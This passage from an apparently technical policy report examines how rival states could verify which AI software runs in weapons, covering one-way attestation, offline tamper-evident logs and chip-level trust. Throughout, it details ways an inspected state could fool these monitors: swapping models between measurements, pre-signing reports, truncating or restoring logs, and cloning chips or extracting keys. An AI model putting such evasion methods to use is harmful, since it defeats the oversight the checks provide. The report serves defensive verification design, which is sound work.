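The main technical weakness is reliability, because the receiver can't request a lost packet again. When Story and den Besten sent data with netcat, a basic networking tool, only 93.89 percent of transfers succeeded. Nearly all the losses happened because the receiving program was too slow, and better software largely solved the problem. Sending each report three times also helps. If 6.11 percent of transfers fail independently, all three copies will fail for about one report in 4,400. Losses tend to come in clusters, so the owner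 should space the copies out. Even so, the verifying state can't tell whether a missing report was lost or never sent.

### Which way the diode points

Armed forces and intelligence agencies mostly point data diodes into their classified networks, so data can enter but secrets cannot leave, even if hostile software gets in. Operators of nuclear power plants use diodes mainly to protect the plant from interference, so they point them outward, letting data leave but not enter.

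An attestation diode would have to point outward, contrary to usual military practice. It would protect the system from attack but not its secrets. A report could still contain too much information, its arrival could reveal when a unit was active, and the rival would know exactly which software the system runs. If hostile software had already entered on a USB stick, the diode would give it a way to send secrets out. The owner would therefore want a simple filter in front of the diode that passes only messages of an agreed length at agreed times.

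A one-way channel also gives the owner control over timing. This prevents a rival from demanding a report while a vehicle is trying to hide, but it also rules out surprise checks. And because the rival can't send a nonce, the owner needs another way to show that a report is not an old copy.

### TUDA, step by step

*Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (TUDA; Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues, 2022) replaces the nonce with signed time. The method uses a TPM, the security chip whose registers record which software has loaded. The chip can create a key that works only while those registers hold particular values. It also has a tick counter, which starts from zero when the device starts and counts short intervals, such as 10 milliseconds. The counter doesn't track the date, so the method also needs a time authority, an outside service that signs the current time.

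1. The device starts, and measured boot fills the registers. The chip starts its counter and picks a random session number for this start-up.
2. The chip signs its tick count, L. The device sends a hash of the result to the time authority.
3. The authority signs that hash together with the current time, T, and sends it back.
4. The chip signs its new tick count, R, together with a hash of the authority's reply.
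5. The chip creates a key that works only with the current register values. Its permanent attestation key signs a certificate for the new key that states this restriction.
6. When a report is due, the chip uses the restricted key to sign the tick count at that moment, t.
7. The verifying state checks the signatures, compares the register values with its reference values and converts t into a date.

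The hashes in steps 2 to 4 prove the order of events. The authority must have signed the time after tick L and before tick R. If each tick lasts d seconds, the chip made its report between these two times:

T + (t − R)d and T + (t − L)d

Suppose the authority's timestamp is 06:00:00, a tick lasts 10 milliseconds, L is 1,000 and R is 1,200. A report signed at tick 361,200 was therefore signed between 07:00:00 and 07:00:02. The chip's clock will also drift. An error of 20 parts per million, typical of a quartz watch, adds up to about 52 seconds in a month.

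The signature in step 6 covers only a time, but it also proves the state of the software, because the key works only in that state. The time is part of the evidence, so the verifying country can judge it months later. Fuchs and colleagues intended the method partly for devices that are sometimes offline, and they suggest about one report a minute for an audit log.

They also write that the method can cross "diode-like" security equipment. The reports can, but steps 2 and 3 cannot, because they need a message out and a reply. The counter resets whenever the device restarts, so each restart requires another exchange. The owner could put a time authority inside the air gap, but the verifying state would then have to trust a clock on its rival's premises, and whoever controls that clock can put a false date on every report.

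### What replaced TUDA

The draft by Fuchs and colleagues expired on 11 January 2023. No working group had adopted it, its section on security considerations was still a placeholder, and the IETF's status page lists no successor.

The closest current work is *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which defines message formats for the epoch identifiers described earlier and calls their distributor the Epoch Bell. A marker can be a signed time, a random value or a number that always increases. The newest version is a July 2026 draft that expires on 4 January 2027.

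For an isolated system, epoch markers have one clear advantage over TUDA because the device only has to receive a broadcast and doesn't have to send a request. For very slow connections, the draft also lets operators load a list of markers in advance, and the device uses the next one for each report.

An advance list of random markers is dangerous between rivals. An inspected state that received thirty markers for the next thirty days could start the approved model, sign thirty reports in a minute, switch to another model and release one report a day. Birkholz and colleagues warn about this kind of cheating, in which a device produces evidence while in a good state and releases it later.

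A tick counter would expose the trick. If each tick lasts 10 milliseconds, reports from consecutive days should be about 8.6 million ticks apart, but reports produced by the trick would be only a few hundred apart. So a design for rival states should probably combine markers from outside with a counter inside the chip. It would still depend on the Epoch Bell's future markers staying secret, because anyone who obtained them could prepare reports ahead of time.

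### Bracketing a report between two events

The two states can also date a report without a time authority. They need a public value that nobody could have known before a certain time, and a record of when a hash of the report reached the verifying state.

Suppose they hash together the day's closing prices from both countries' stock exchanges. The inspected state might be able to manipulate its own exchange, but it can't predict every price on its rival's. A check could then run like this:

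| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 21:00 | The last prices appear, which fixes the public value |
| Tuesday, 06:00 | An officer enters the value into the device |
| Tuesday, 06:01 | The chip signs the value together with the measurements |
| Tuesday, 06:05 | A 32-byte hash of the signed report reaches the verifying state |

The report contains the public value released on Monday at 21:00, and the verifying state had the hash by Tuesday at 06:05, so the chip must have signed the report in the nine hours and five minutes between. If the public value changed every minute and were entered automatically, this period could be cut to a few minutes.

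Once the hash has been sent, the full report can follow, because the inspected state can't change the report without changing the hash. Until the report arrives, the rival can't learn its contents from the hash, which covers a signature the rival can't guess. Sending the hash early also protects against forgery. Even if the inspected state extracted the chip's key a year later, it couldn't produce a different report that matched the old hash.

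A daily bracket alone is weak evidence about the rest of the day, because a cheat could run the approved model for five minutes each morning and another model the rest of the time. The session number in TUDA would help. Software cannot return the boot registers to an earlier value without a restart, and a restart changes the session number. If Monday's and Tuesday's reports have the same session number and register values, the device did not restart between them and no other measured program loaded. That is much stronger evidence, at least for a server that runs continuously. It is of little use for a vehicle whose crew switches it off every night, and it provides no evidence about a second computer.

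The public value can also restore some surprise. The states could hash it with each device's number and require a report that day from any device whose result is divisible by thirty. About two launchers in a brigade of 60 would have to report each day, and nobody could know in advance which ones. But if the launchers had nine hours to respond, a cheat would have time to reinstall the approved model before reporting.

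### Getting the public value in

The safest way to enter the random marker into the device is to type it. A 256-bit marker takes 64 hexadecimal characters. Birkholz and colleagues require at least 64 random bits, which would take only 16 characters. If the keypad connects only to the signing chip, an attacker has almost nothing to exploit. Typing is laborious because someone has to visit every device for every check, and a typing error wastes the report. A USB stick would be quicker, but Story and den Besten consider USB transfers across an air gap insecure.

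A broadcast is more practical for a large fleet. In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) propose sending data to isolated AI terminals by television, radio or satellite broadcast. The receivers have no transmitter, so listening does not reveal their location. Srinivasan and Vasu argue that an attacker cannot reach such a terminal over a network. They have filed for a patent on parts of the design.

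Their argument doesn't cover an attacker with a radio transmitter near the antenna, because their definition of a remote attacker excludes one. In a war, an enemy army may well have such a transmitter. They also acknowledge that broadcast data could exploit a flaw in the software that decodes it. They propose checking a signature before any other software processes the data, but the terminal then has to trust whoever runs the broadcast.

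Attestation needs much less than a terminal does. The receiver can accept exactly 32 bytes and discard everything else, so there is little to decode. A false value also can't produce false evidence, because the verifying state would not recognise it and the report would fail.

GCSB's *Diodes*, a chapter of New Zealand's government security manual, explains that one-way links require separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, which makes it much harder to attack a network and extract information by the same path. Putting a broadcast receiver and an outward diode on the same machine brings back some of that risk, because the machine then has a path in each direction. How much risk depends on the inward path, and an attacker can send very little through one that carries 32 bytes a day.

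### What treaty bodies already do

International organisations already collect data from sites they do not control. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations, located in many states, to detect nuclear explosions. The stations authenticate their data at the source and send it in near real time, according to *Putting the CTBT into practice*. In April 2026 the CTBTO taught station staff to generate signing keys and install certificates, the documents used to verify those keys, in its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

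Sandia National Laboratories recommended public-key signatures for this network in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*. They suit a treaty with many members because every member can check the data without being able to forge it.

Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe a similar project that began in 1999 for an international environmental monitoring body that they do not name. The body's members did not trust one another, so the system had to prevent any one person from controlling a critical part of it. Several operators had to request a certificate before a station's key became valid. Some underground detectors couldn't produce a standard request, so observers at the site collected the public key and vouched for it. Much of the security came from these procedures rather than the cryptography.

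That project's signature scheme would be a poor choice for weapons. Several governments preferred the Digital Signature Standard to RSA because Digital Signature Standard keys could not, in principle, encrypt data, which eased their concerns about exporting encryption. But the standard, like ElGamal's scheme, uses a fresh random number for each signature, which leaves room for a subliminal channel.

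The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also receives data remotely. In the year to June 2025, it approved remote data transmission for routine use at reactors in the United Arab Emirates, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Expanding remote monitoring is a priority in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*.

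These examples show that states will accept signed data channels from sensitive sites, but they are weaker evidence that a state would accept one from a weapon. A seismometer measures the ground and a safeguards camera records a room, whereas an attesting weapon would send data about itself, through hardware that its owner may have built. The host can also end the arrangement. Iran announced in June 2025 that it had stopped cooperating with the IAEA, and it removed the agency's monitoring devices, according to Georgia Tech. That loss of data is obvious, but a similar loss would be much less obvious in a drone fleet that loses aircraft every day.

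### The verifying state's own risk

A one-way channel protects the sender but still exposes the receiver, because the verifying state has to feed data from a hostile government into its own computers. A malformed report could exploit a flaw in the software that reads it, and the attacker might then steal information or make every later check pass.

Commercial verifiers have this problem too. Every type of secure processor produces evidence in its own format, so a verifier needs a separate module for each (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, *TrustMee*, 2026). Trustee, a widely used open-source verifier, has 11, which rely on large libraries with a history of serious flaws. A flaw in any one module can compromise the checks for every type of device.

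TrustMee moves this code out of the verifier. Each piece of evidence comes with, or identifies, the program that checks it. The verifier hashes the program so that the verifier's owner can insist on an approved version. It then runs the program in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that caps the program's computing time and denies it network access if it lacks a trusted signature. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues tested TrustMee on evidence from three types of Intel and AMD processor. It was about as fast as Trustee's existing code for two of them. For the third, it was less than 3 milliseconds slower, with some help from the host computer.

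This is a sensible design for cloud computing, where a processor's manufacturer has a reputation to protect and usually no quarrel with the customer. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the hardware cannot sign false measurements, that approved checking programs interpret the evidence correctly and that nothing can escape the sandbox. Between rival states, the inspected state's own industry might make the processor and write the checking program. The sandbox would stop that program from damaging the verifier but not from accepting forged evidence. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that TrustMee cannot detect an approved program that gives wrong answers. The sandbox is also an attractive target for an intelligence service, and researchers have found two flaws in its underlying compiler that could have let a program escape.

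Rival states would do better to make the evidence so simple that it hardly needs interpreting. They could agree on a report of exactly 476 bytes: 32 for the public value, 32 for the measurement, 16 for the session number, 8 for the tick count, 4 for the device number and 384 for an RSA signature. If they exchanged public keys in advance, they wouldn't need to read certificates. If they also agreed on a list of acceptable register values, they could leave out the start-up log, which is the longest and most revealing part of ordinary evidence. Fuchs and colleagues allow for both simplifications.

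The verifying state could then write its own short checking program and run it on an isolated computer, behind a diode that lets reports in and nothing out. A second computer with different hardware and a separately written program could check the same reports, so a rival would have to compromise both to hide a failure. The fixed format would work for two states checking a few agreed systems, though it would be too rigid for a cloud company that supports a dozen kinds of processor. It would also make it easier for the inspected state to see exactly what it was disclosing.

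## Can a system log evidence offline and hand it over later?

A report sent through a data diode or carried out by an officer still has to go out while it is recent. A submarine on patrol or a missile launcher hidden in a forest can't send anything, but it can keep an offline log, a tamper-evident series of measurements that stays on the device until someone collects it.

The log is easy to store, because three months of hourly measurements take up less space than a phone photograph. The problem is that the state it might incriminate holds the log during those months.

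### How ERASMUS works

*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) presents a detailed design of this kind, intended to catch malware on small unattended devices. Ordinary attestation examines a device only when somebody asks, so it misses malware that arrives after one check and leaves before the next. An ERASMUS device measures itself on a schedule, and the verifier collects the results later.

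At time t the device stores

M_t = ⟨t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t))⟩

Here mem_t is the content of the device's memory at that moment and H is a hash function. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key K can compute. The device and the verifier must share K, because the same key makes and checks the tag.

The hardware lets only the measuring code read the key K, and other software can't alter that code. The measurements are stored in unprotected memory, so malware can delete or corrupt them. But it can't forge replacements, so the missing or corrupted measurements reveal its presence.

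The clock needs protection too, because malware that can reset it can hide an infection. In an attack described by Carpent and colleagues, malware arrives at 12:00 and a measurement at 12:30 detects it. The malware deletes that measurement, sets the clock back to 12:00 and leaves. When the clock reaches 12:30 again, the device is clean and stores a good measurement. The malware then returns and corrects the clock, and the log shows no sign of the infection. To prevent this, one test version uses a 64-bit register that counts processor cycles as its clock, and the designers removed the wire that would let software write to it.

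The device stores its measurements in a circular buffer with n slots. If T_M is the time between measurements, the measurement at time t goes into slot ⌊t/T_M⌋ mod n. Once the buffer is full, each new measurement overwrites the oldest, so the verifier has to collect at least once every n × T_M to avoid missing any. Collection is quick because the device only copies out what it has stored.

Carpent and colleagues use the term "quality of attestation" for how well such a system covers a device over time. It depends mainly on T_M, the time between measurements, and T_C, the time between collections. T_M determines how long unapproved software can run without being recorded, and T_C determines how long the verifier may wait to find out. In live attestation the two are equal, because every check is also a measurement. Separating them suits a submarine, which can measure every hour and report every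 three months. But a long T_C is riskier between rivals than in a factory, since the unapproved software may have served its purpose before anyone reads the log.

Nobody has a good rule for choosing T_M. *ESAU* (2026), a design for large groups of networked devices, found no practical standard in earlier studies and uses 30 minutes to an hour. Keylime, a TPM-based attestation system, defaults to two seconds.

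### A 90-day patrol

Suppose a submarine's computer records a signed hash of its AI software every hour for 90 days. That makes 24 × 90 = 2,160 entries. Each entry takes 104 bytes (8 for the time, 32 for the hash and 64 for the signature), so the whole log takes about 225 KB.

If the crew swaps in a different model for 20 minutes, starting at a random time, hourly measurements will miss the swap two times in three. The chance of missing all of ten such swaps is less than 2 percent. But a crew that knows the schedule can avoid detection every time by starting each swap just after a measurement.

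ERASMUS can therefore vary the interval. A pseudo-random generator seeded with K produces a number x, and the device waits (x mod (U − L)) + L seconds, where L and U are the shortest and longest waits allowed. The device hides the timer from other software. Varying the interval helps less if L is large. With a minimum wait of 30 minutes, a 20-minute swap right after a measurement always escapes detection, and the crew may well notice when a measurement happens because hashing keeps the processor busy.

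A better rule gives every minute the same 1-in-60 chance of a measurement, whatever happened before. A 20-minute swap then has a (59/60)^20 chance of going undetected, about 71 percent, whenever it starts. Raising the chance of a measurement to 1 in 10 cuts this to 12 percent and makes the log about six times as long, but still only 1.35 MB.

Hashing time is a more serious limit. On a 1 GHz board, ERASMUS took 285.6 milliseconds to measure 10 MB of memory and 0.015 milliseconds to hand over stored results. At that speed, hashing 8 GB of model weights would take nearly four minutes. A modern processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions hashes roughly one to two gigabytes a second, so 8 GB takes only four to eight seconds. Larger models can be split among many cores.

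An 8 MHz microcontroller took 7 seconds to measure 10 KB, and at that rate it would need about 65 days for 8 GB. A chip of that class could sign a measurement of the weights, but it would have to rely on a faster processor to make the measurement correctly.

### Catching a swap between measurements

Measuring more often narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) instead proposes RATA, a design in which an added circuit records the time of the latest write to the protected memory, and each measurement includes that time. (TOCTOU, or "time of check to time of use", is the gap between checking software and running it.)

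If the crew loaded the approved model on 1 March and the last write was also on 1 March, nobody has changed the model since. Swapping in another model for 20 minutes would require one write to install it and another to restore the approved one, so the next measurement would show a later write time. RATA also reduces computation, because the device rarely has to rehash its whole memory. On an 8 MHz chip with 8 KB of program memory, a check takes about 50 milliseconds instead of a second, according to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024). *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) extends protection against such swaps to networks of simple devices, with one version for devices without a real-time clock.

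For an AI system, this would be a large improvement over hourly hashing. But the test chips have kilobytes of memory, whereas a large model's weights usually sit in the memory of a graphics processor, whose manufacturer would have to build in the monitoring circuit.

Weapons also can't always stop to measure themselves. An air-defence computer shouldn't spend eight seconds hashing its memory while a missile approaches. Carpent and colleagues suggest letting the device abort a measurement and repeat it later within an agreed window, but they admit that malware could abort every measurement or pretend to have done so. A hostile owner could do the same and claim an emergency each time. *SMARM+* (2026) analyses and improves shuffled measurement, in which a device hashes blocks of memory in a secret random order. The device can then pause between blocks without revealing where malware could hide.

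### When the verifier is a rival

The shared key in ERASMUS suits a company that checks its own sensors, but it would make the log useless as evidence between rival states. The verifying state could forge an entry showing banned software, an inspected state caught by a genuine entry could claim it was forged, and no third party could tell which state was lying.

Public-key signatures solve this. Carpent and colleagues mention the option and say that it only makes each measurement more expensive.

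The random schedule would also have to change. A verifier can use the secret key K to work out when each measurement was due, but with only a public key it couldn't tell a skipped measurement from a long scheduled gap. The signing chip could instead set the schedule from a new secret seed for each patrol and reveal the seed at collection, when knowing it no longer helps anyone cheat.

The larger change is the attacker. ERASMUS defends against malware, which can't open the case, so its clock resists software but not physical tampering by a state's engineers. ERASMUS can also treat a missing entry as a sign of infection, because the device's owner wants to know about infections. A state under inspection could blame the missing entry on a failed battery.

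Commercial logs have a similar weakness. Amazon's CloudTrail protects its customers' logs with hashes, but the customers have to trust Amazon. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, points out that this arrangement fails when the operator is a party to the dispute.

### Deleted endings

A signature on each entry prevents changes to that entry, but it doesn't show whether others are missing. A hash chain links them, much as a TPM's registers link start-up measurements:

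h_i = H(i ‖ e_i ‖ h_(i−1))

Here e_i is entry number i. If someone removes or changes entry 500, the log no longer matches its final hash.

If someone removes the most recent entries from a hash chain, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. An inspected state that ran a banned model on day 80 could hand over the first 79 days and report that the recorder had broken. *BioFirewall* addresses this by having a second party hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

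*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on autonomous AI agents, shows that a checkpoint recording a log's length and latest hash exposes any log shorter than the recorded length. Someone can still delete entries made after the last checkpoint without detection. A launcher in a depot that sends its rival a checkpoint every day can therefore lose at most a day of evidence undetected, while a submarine that sends nothing until it returns could lose the evidence from its entire patrol.

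The submarine needs a monotonic counter, a number inside the signing chip that can only go up. Many TPMs have one. The chip raises the counter by one for each entry and signs the new value with the measurement. When the boat returns, an inspector gives the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it together with the current count. If the count is 2,160 and the log ends at 1,900, then 260 entries are missing. This works without any contact during the patrol, as long as the owner can't tamper with the chip.

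### Keys that expire

An attacker who steals a signing key in June can also use it to forge entries dated May. Schneier and Kelsey addressed this with a log whose key keeps changing, according to the history in *VCT* (2026), a system for verifying chatbot transcripts. Bellare and Yee later named the goal forward integrity. In a simple version, the device hashes its key after every entry to get the next one, k_(i+1) = H(k_i), and erases the old key. Nobody can reverse the hash, so someone who steals key 1,900 can't calculate key 1,899.

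Such logs are easy to get wrong. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that stored its authentication tags unencrypted beside the entries. An intruder could delete the latest entries and replace the current tag with an old one, and the shortened log would still pass verification. The paper's own system, Nitro, keeps one running tag for the whole log and encrypts the copies it occasionally saves.

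Zhao and colleagues also found that competing loggers lost 31 to 98 percent of their data under heavy load, while Nitro lost almost none. Taking hourly measurements would never overload a logger, but recording every output of an AI system might. To a rival state, every entry lost to overload would look like a deletion.

Nitro can't be used in a weapon without changes, because the logger and the auditor start with a shared secret. Its security also depends on nobody being able to recover a key after the device has overwritten it. An owner who copied the first key could calculate all the later ones.

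The states could use public keys here as well. Before the patrol, the chip would generate 90 key pairs, one for each day, and give the verifying state a hash of all 90 public keys. It would destroy each private key at the end of its day. An owner who broke into the chip on day 60 could then forge entries for day 60 onwards, but not for the first 59 days.

### Restored disks, duplicate chips and power cuts

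An owner can also copy the computer's whole disk, run a banned model for a day and then restore the copy. The restored log contains no trace of that day. A counter on the disk would be restored too, but a counter in a separate chip would keep its value and reveal the change. For example, the disk might hold 700 entries when the chip has counted 724. Virtual machines are a particular danger because their TPM is often software whose state the operator can copy like any other file, so the log needs a physical chip.

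A counter does not protect against duplicate chips. If the owner can make a second chip with the same key, it can keep one in an office with a machine that runs the approved model, and so produce a flawless log while the submarine runs other software. The verifying state would notice only if it saw two different entries with the same number, and a careful owner would show it only one of the logs. Protection therefore depends on whether the owner can extract the key.

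Clock drift is less worrying, because a quartz clock might be off by only about 2.6 minutes after 90 days. That hardly matters for hourly entries, and the inspector can measure the error at collection. But if the owner supplies the chip's clock signal from outside, they could pause it during a swap and then run it slightly fast to make up the lost time, so the oscillator should be inside the sealed chip.

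Power loss weakens the evidence more. If a vehicle's computer runs for 8 hours a day, the log will have about 720 entries after 90 days and nothing for the other 1,440 hours. The computer was probably off during those hours, but the owner could have disconnected the chip and run something else. A small battery would let the chip record exactly how long each gap lasted, but not what happened during it.

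A sudden power cut can also make an intact log look as if someone had tampered with it. If the chip raises its counter before the disk stores the entry, a cut between the two steps leaves a gap in the numbering. If the disk stores the entry first, the cut can leave two entries with the same number. The chip should therefore keep a copy of its latest entry, which takes only 104 bytes, until the disk confirms that the entry is stored.

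### Committing now and opening later

Even an old log can reveal when a launcher had power, how often its crew restarted it and when its software changed. The owner may want to lock the log's contents now, so that nobody can rewrite them, without showing them yet.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a method for this, designed with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of talks, but that would have meant handing over a list of targets.

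The method divides the map into a grid of 151,200 points. For each point, North Korea writes down what is there, or that nothing is. It adds a random number, so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash, and hashes the result. It then hashes these values in pairs and repeats the process on the results until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. North Korea hands over only the root, which could fit on a slip of paper.

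To disclose one site later, North Korea reveals the data for that point and one neighbouring hash for each of the tree's 18 levels. The United States recalculates the root from these and learns nothing about any other site. If the United States suspects a place, it can name the coordinates, and North Korea can show whether it declared a site there. If it didn't, inspectors would have to visit.

The same structure suits an offline log. The tree would have one leaf for each of the 2,160 hours, including any hour without a measurement. If the two states later argued about what a launcher was running at 03:00 on 14 May, the owner would have to reveal only that hour's record. The proof would need 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

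The verifying state could also open a random sample of entries. If 5 percent of all entries show the wrong software, a sample of 50 has a more than 90 percent chance of including at least one such entry. Using public random numbers to pick the sample would stop either side from rigging it. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests using such numbers to choose which missile silos a state should show to be empty.

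Philippe and colleagues also describe regular signed commitments, each containing a hash of the previous one, which would bind a state to its whole history. The commitments include a random number from the inspectors to show that they are not old ones. This serves the same purpose as the time bracketing used for one-way reports.

A commitment prevents a state from changing its declaration later, but the declaration may have been false when the state made it. Under the North Korean plan, inspectors check the declaration by visiting the sites. With a log, the only assurance that the entries are true comes from the chip that signed them, so escrow keeps the log secret and prevents later changes but adds no new evidence about the software.

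The escrow is only a proposal, like other uses of the idea in arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) recounts that in 1990 Richard Garwin suggested cryptographic commitments for NATO and Soviet conventional forces. In the same paper, Perry and Zhukov propose a "Warhead Passport" that would track individual warheads while hiding sensitive details.

### Will the hashes and signatures last?

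A log from 2027 might matter in a dispute in 2040, so its cryptography has to stay secure that long. AI systems found several important cryptographic results in 2026. These results do not seriously weaken hash functions, but they give designers reasons to worry about signatures.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time to solve. The new algorithm does not help an attacker who writes the search for a matching hash as a 3-SAT problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, adds that the result gives nothing new for many other hard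 problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

Hash functions are part of symmetric cryptography. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) expects this kind of cryptography to withstand attacks found by AI. Aumasson, a cryptographer, co-wrote the specification of BLAKE2, the hash function used for ERASMUS's 285.6-millisecond result. His evidence includes an AI-found attack on AES, the standard cipher, that reached only 7 of its 10 rounds.

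When a hash function fails, the first successful attack is usually a collision, a pair of different files with the same hash. Finding one for a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 attempts, compared with 2^256 to match a given file's hash. The lower number applies if the inspected state trained the model, because it could prepare an innocent version and a dangerous one with the same hash before seeking approval. Even 2^128 attempts are far from feasible today. For extra safety, Philippe and colleagues suggest combining hash functions so that a forger has to break all of them, and making new commitments if one of the functions starts to look weak. Storing a second 32-byte hash would add only about 69 KB to the submarine's log.

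Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review, and the AI took about 60 hours to find the attack, according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the US standards process.

In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA, a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. The attack doesn't break the standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that it would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks that are already impractical. The group expects the attack to improve, though, and recommends using the highest security level an application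 can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace.

Two days later, the NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) then announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use ECDSA P-256. That scheme produces 64-byte signatures, the size assumed in the submarine example. *OpenAI, Anthropic* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that both companies also say the weaknesses found with their unreleased models pose no immediate threat. Even so, P-256 is now a poor choice for evidence that has to last until 2040.

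Early commitment removes much of the danger, just as it protects one-way reports against a stolen key. The signature only has to remain secure until the root is handed over, and after that the evidence depends on the hash.

The chip could also use a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. SLH-DSA, the US standard for these, has signatures of at least 7,856 bytes. The submarine's log would be about 17 MB if the chip signed every hour, or about 0.8 MB if it signed the chain once a day. Some other hash-based schemes have smaller signatures but must never use the same internal key twice. An owner who restored the chip to an earlier state could make it reuse a key, and might then be able to forge entries.

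The earlier advice to use RSA in a fixed format does not provide quantum resistance, because a large quantum computer could forge RSA signatures. SLH-DSA should withstand such a computer, but each signature contains a random-looking value that could carry a hidden message. This risk matters mainly if a rival supplies the chip.

The choice is also hard to reverse. The NSA warns that the cryptography in hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase, and new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An attestation agreement meant to last decades would need a procedure for replacing the signing chips, with both states present for the change of keys.

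## Can the evidence be trusted when the inspected state owns the hardware?

One-way reports and offline logs both depend on a signing key inside a chip. The inspected state owns that chip, can study it in a laboratory for years, and may have built it. A rival that accepts the signature is assuming that the inspected state cannot obtain the key.

### From the signature back to the factory

AMD's server processors are a good example of how far back this trust goes. Their SEV-SNP feature runs a program in encrypted memory and signs a measurement of what it loaded. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how a verifier traces that signature to its source:

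1. The signature comes from a key that belongs to one chip running one version of its firmware.
2. The chip derives this key from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon at the factory.
3. AMD issues a certificate for the key and signs it with an intermediate key, which covers a whole family of processors.
4. AMD's root key signs the certificate for the intermediate key. Only AMD vouches for the root key.

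The verifier should keep its own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a fake one. If every signature is valid, the verifier knows that AMD certified the key, but it must still assume that AMD is honest and that the secrets fused into the chip have not leaked. Asad and colleagues describe the design as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

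Other systems concentrate trust in the same way. Sfyrakis and Gross (2020) report in *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* that a TPM's first key dates from its manufacture and that Intel entirely controlled attestation for its SGX processors. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. A manufacturer could therefore sign false evidence for a chip it had made, and so could a government able to compel the manufacturer.

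A cloud customer can usually accept this. Two rival states would first have to agree on a manufacturer.

### Who could make the chip?

If a company in the inspected state makes the chip, the state can cheat without extracting the chip's key, because the company can certify a second key for use outside the weapon.

If the company that makes the chip is in the verifying state, the inspected state has to put a rival's chip into its own weapon. The chip might contain a hidden circuit that shuts the weapon down. Philippe and d'Errico (2020) warn in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* that even complete access to a device's electronics cannot entirely rule out such circuits. The verifying state could also use the manufacturer's secrets to fake a report of banned software and accuse the inspected state.

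A neutral country could make the chip instead. For the most advanced AI processors, there is no obvious candidate that both the United States and China would accept. But a signing chip is much simpler, and older factories in many countries could produce one. Each state would still have to believe that the other had not infiltrated the factory.

Each state could also supply its own chip, and a report would count only if both chips had signed it. The verifying state could no longer fake a report, because it wouldn't have the other chip's key. To cheat, the inspected state would have to break into its rival's chip, which is harder than getting a copy of a key from its own factory. The inspected state would still have a rival's chip in its weapon, but it could put its own filter between that chip and everything else.

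Many weapons contain a foreign commercial module, such as the grey-market Nvidia processors in Russian drones. If Ukraine were the verifying state, Nvidia would have to vouch for processors that it never sold to their present owner, and it could not know what Russian engineers had done to them before installing them. This weakens the apparent advantage of a module that neither state made.

### What an owner can do with unlimited time

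AMD's design treats the software that manages a server as hostile, but Asad and colleagues explain that it trusts whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the chip. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) draws the same conclusion about Intel and AMD processors, since attestation gives no details about a machine's surroundings. This trust is a problem between rival states because the host is the state being inspected.

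A state can also buy more copies of a chip than an ordinary thief could, and destroy most of them while learning how to open one. Suppose each attempt to extract a key ruins the chip and succeeds one time in twenty. After 60 attempts, the state has a 95 percent chance of having extracted at least one key, which still works after its chip is destroyed.

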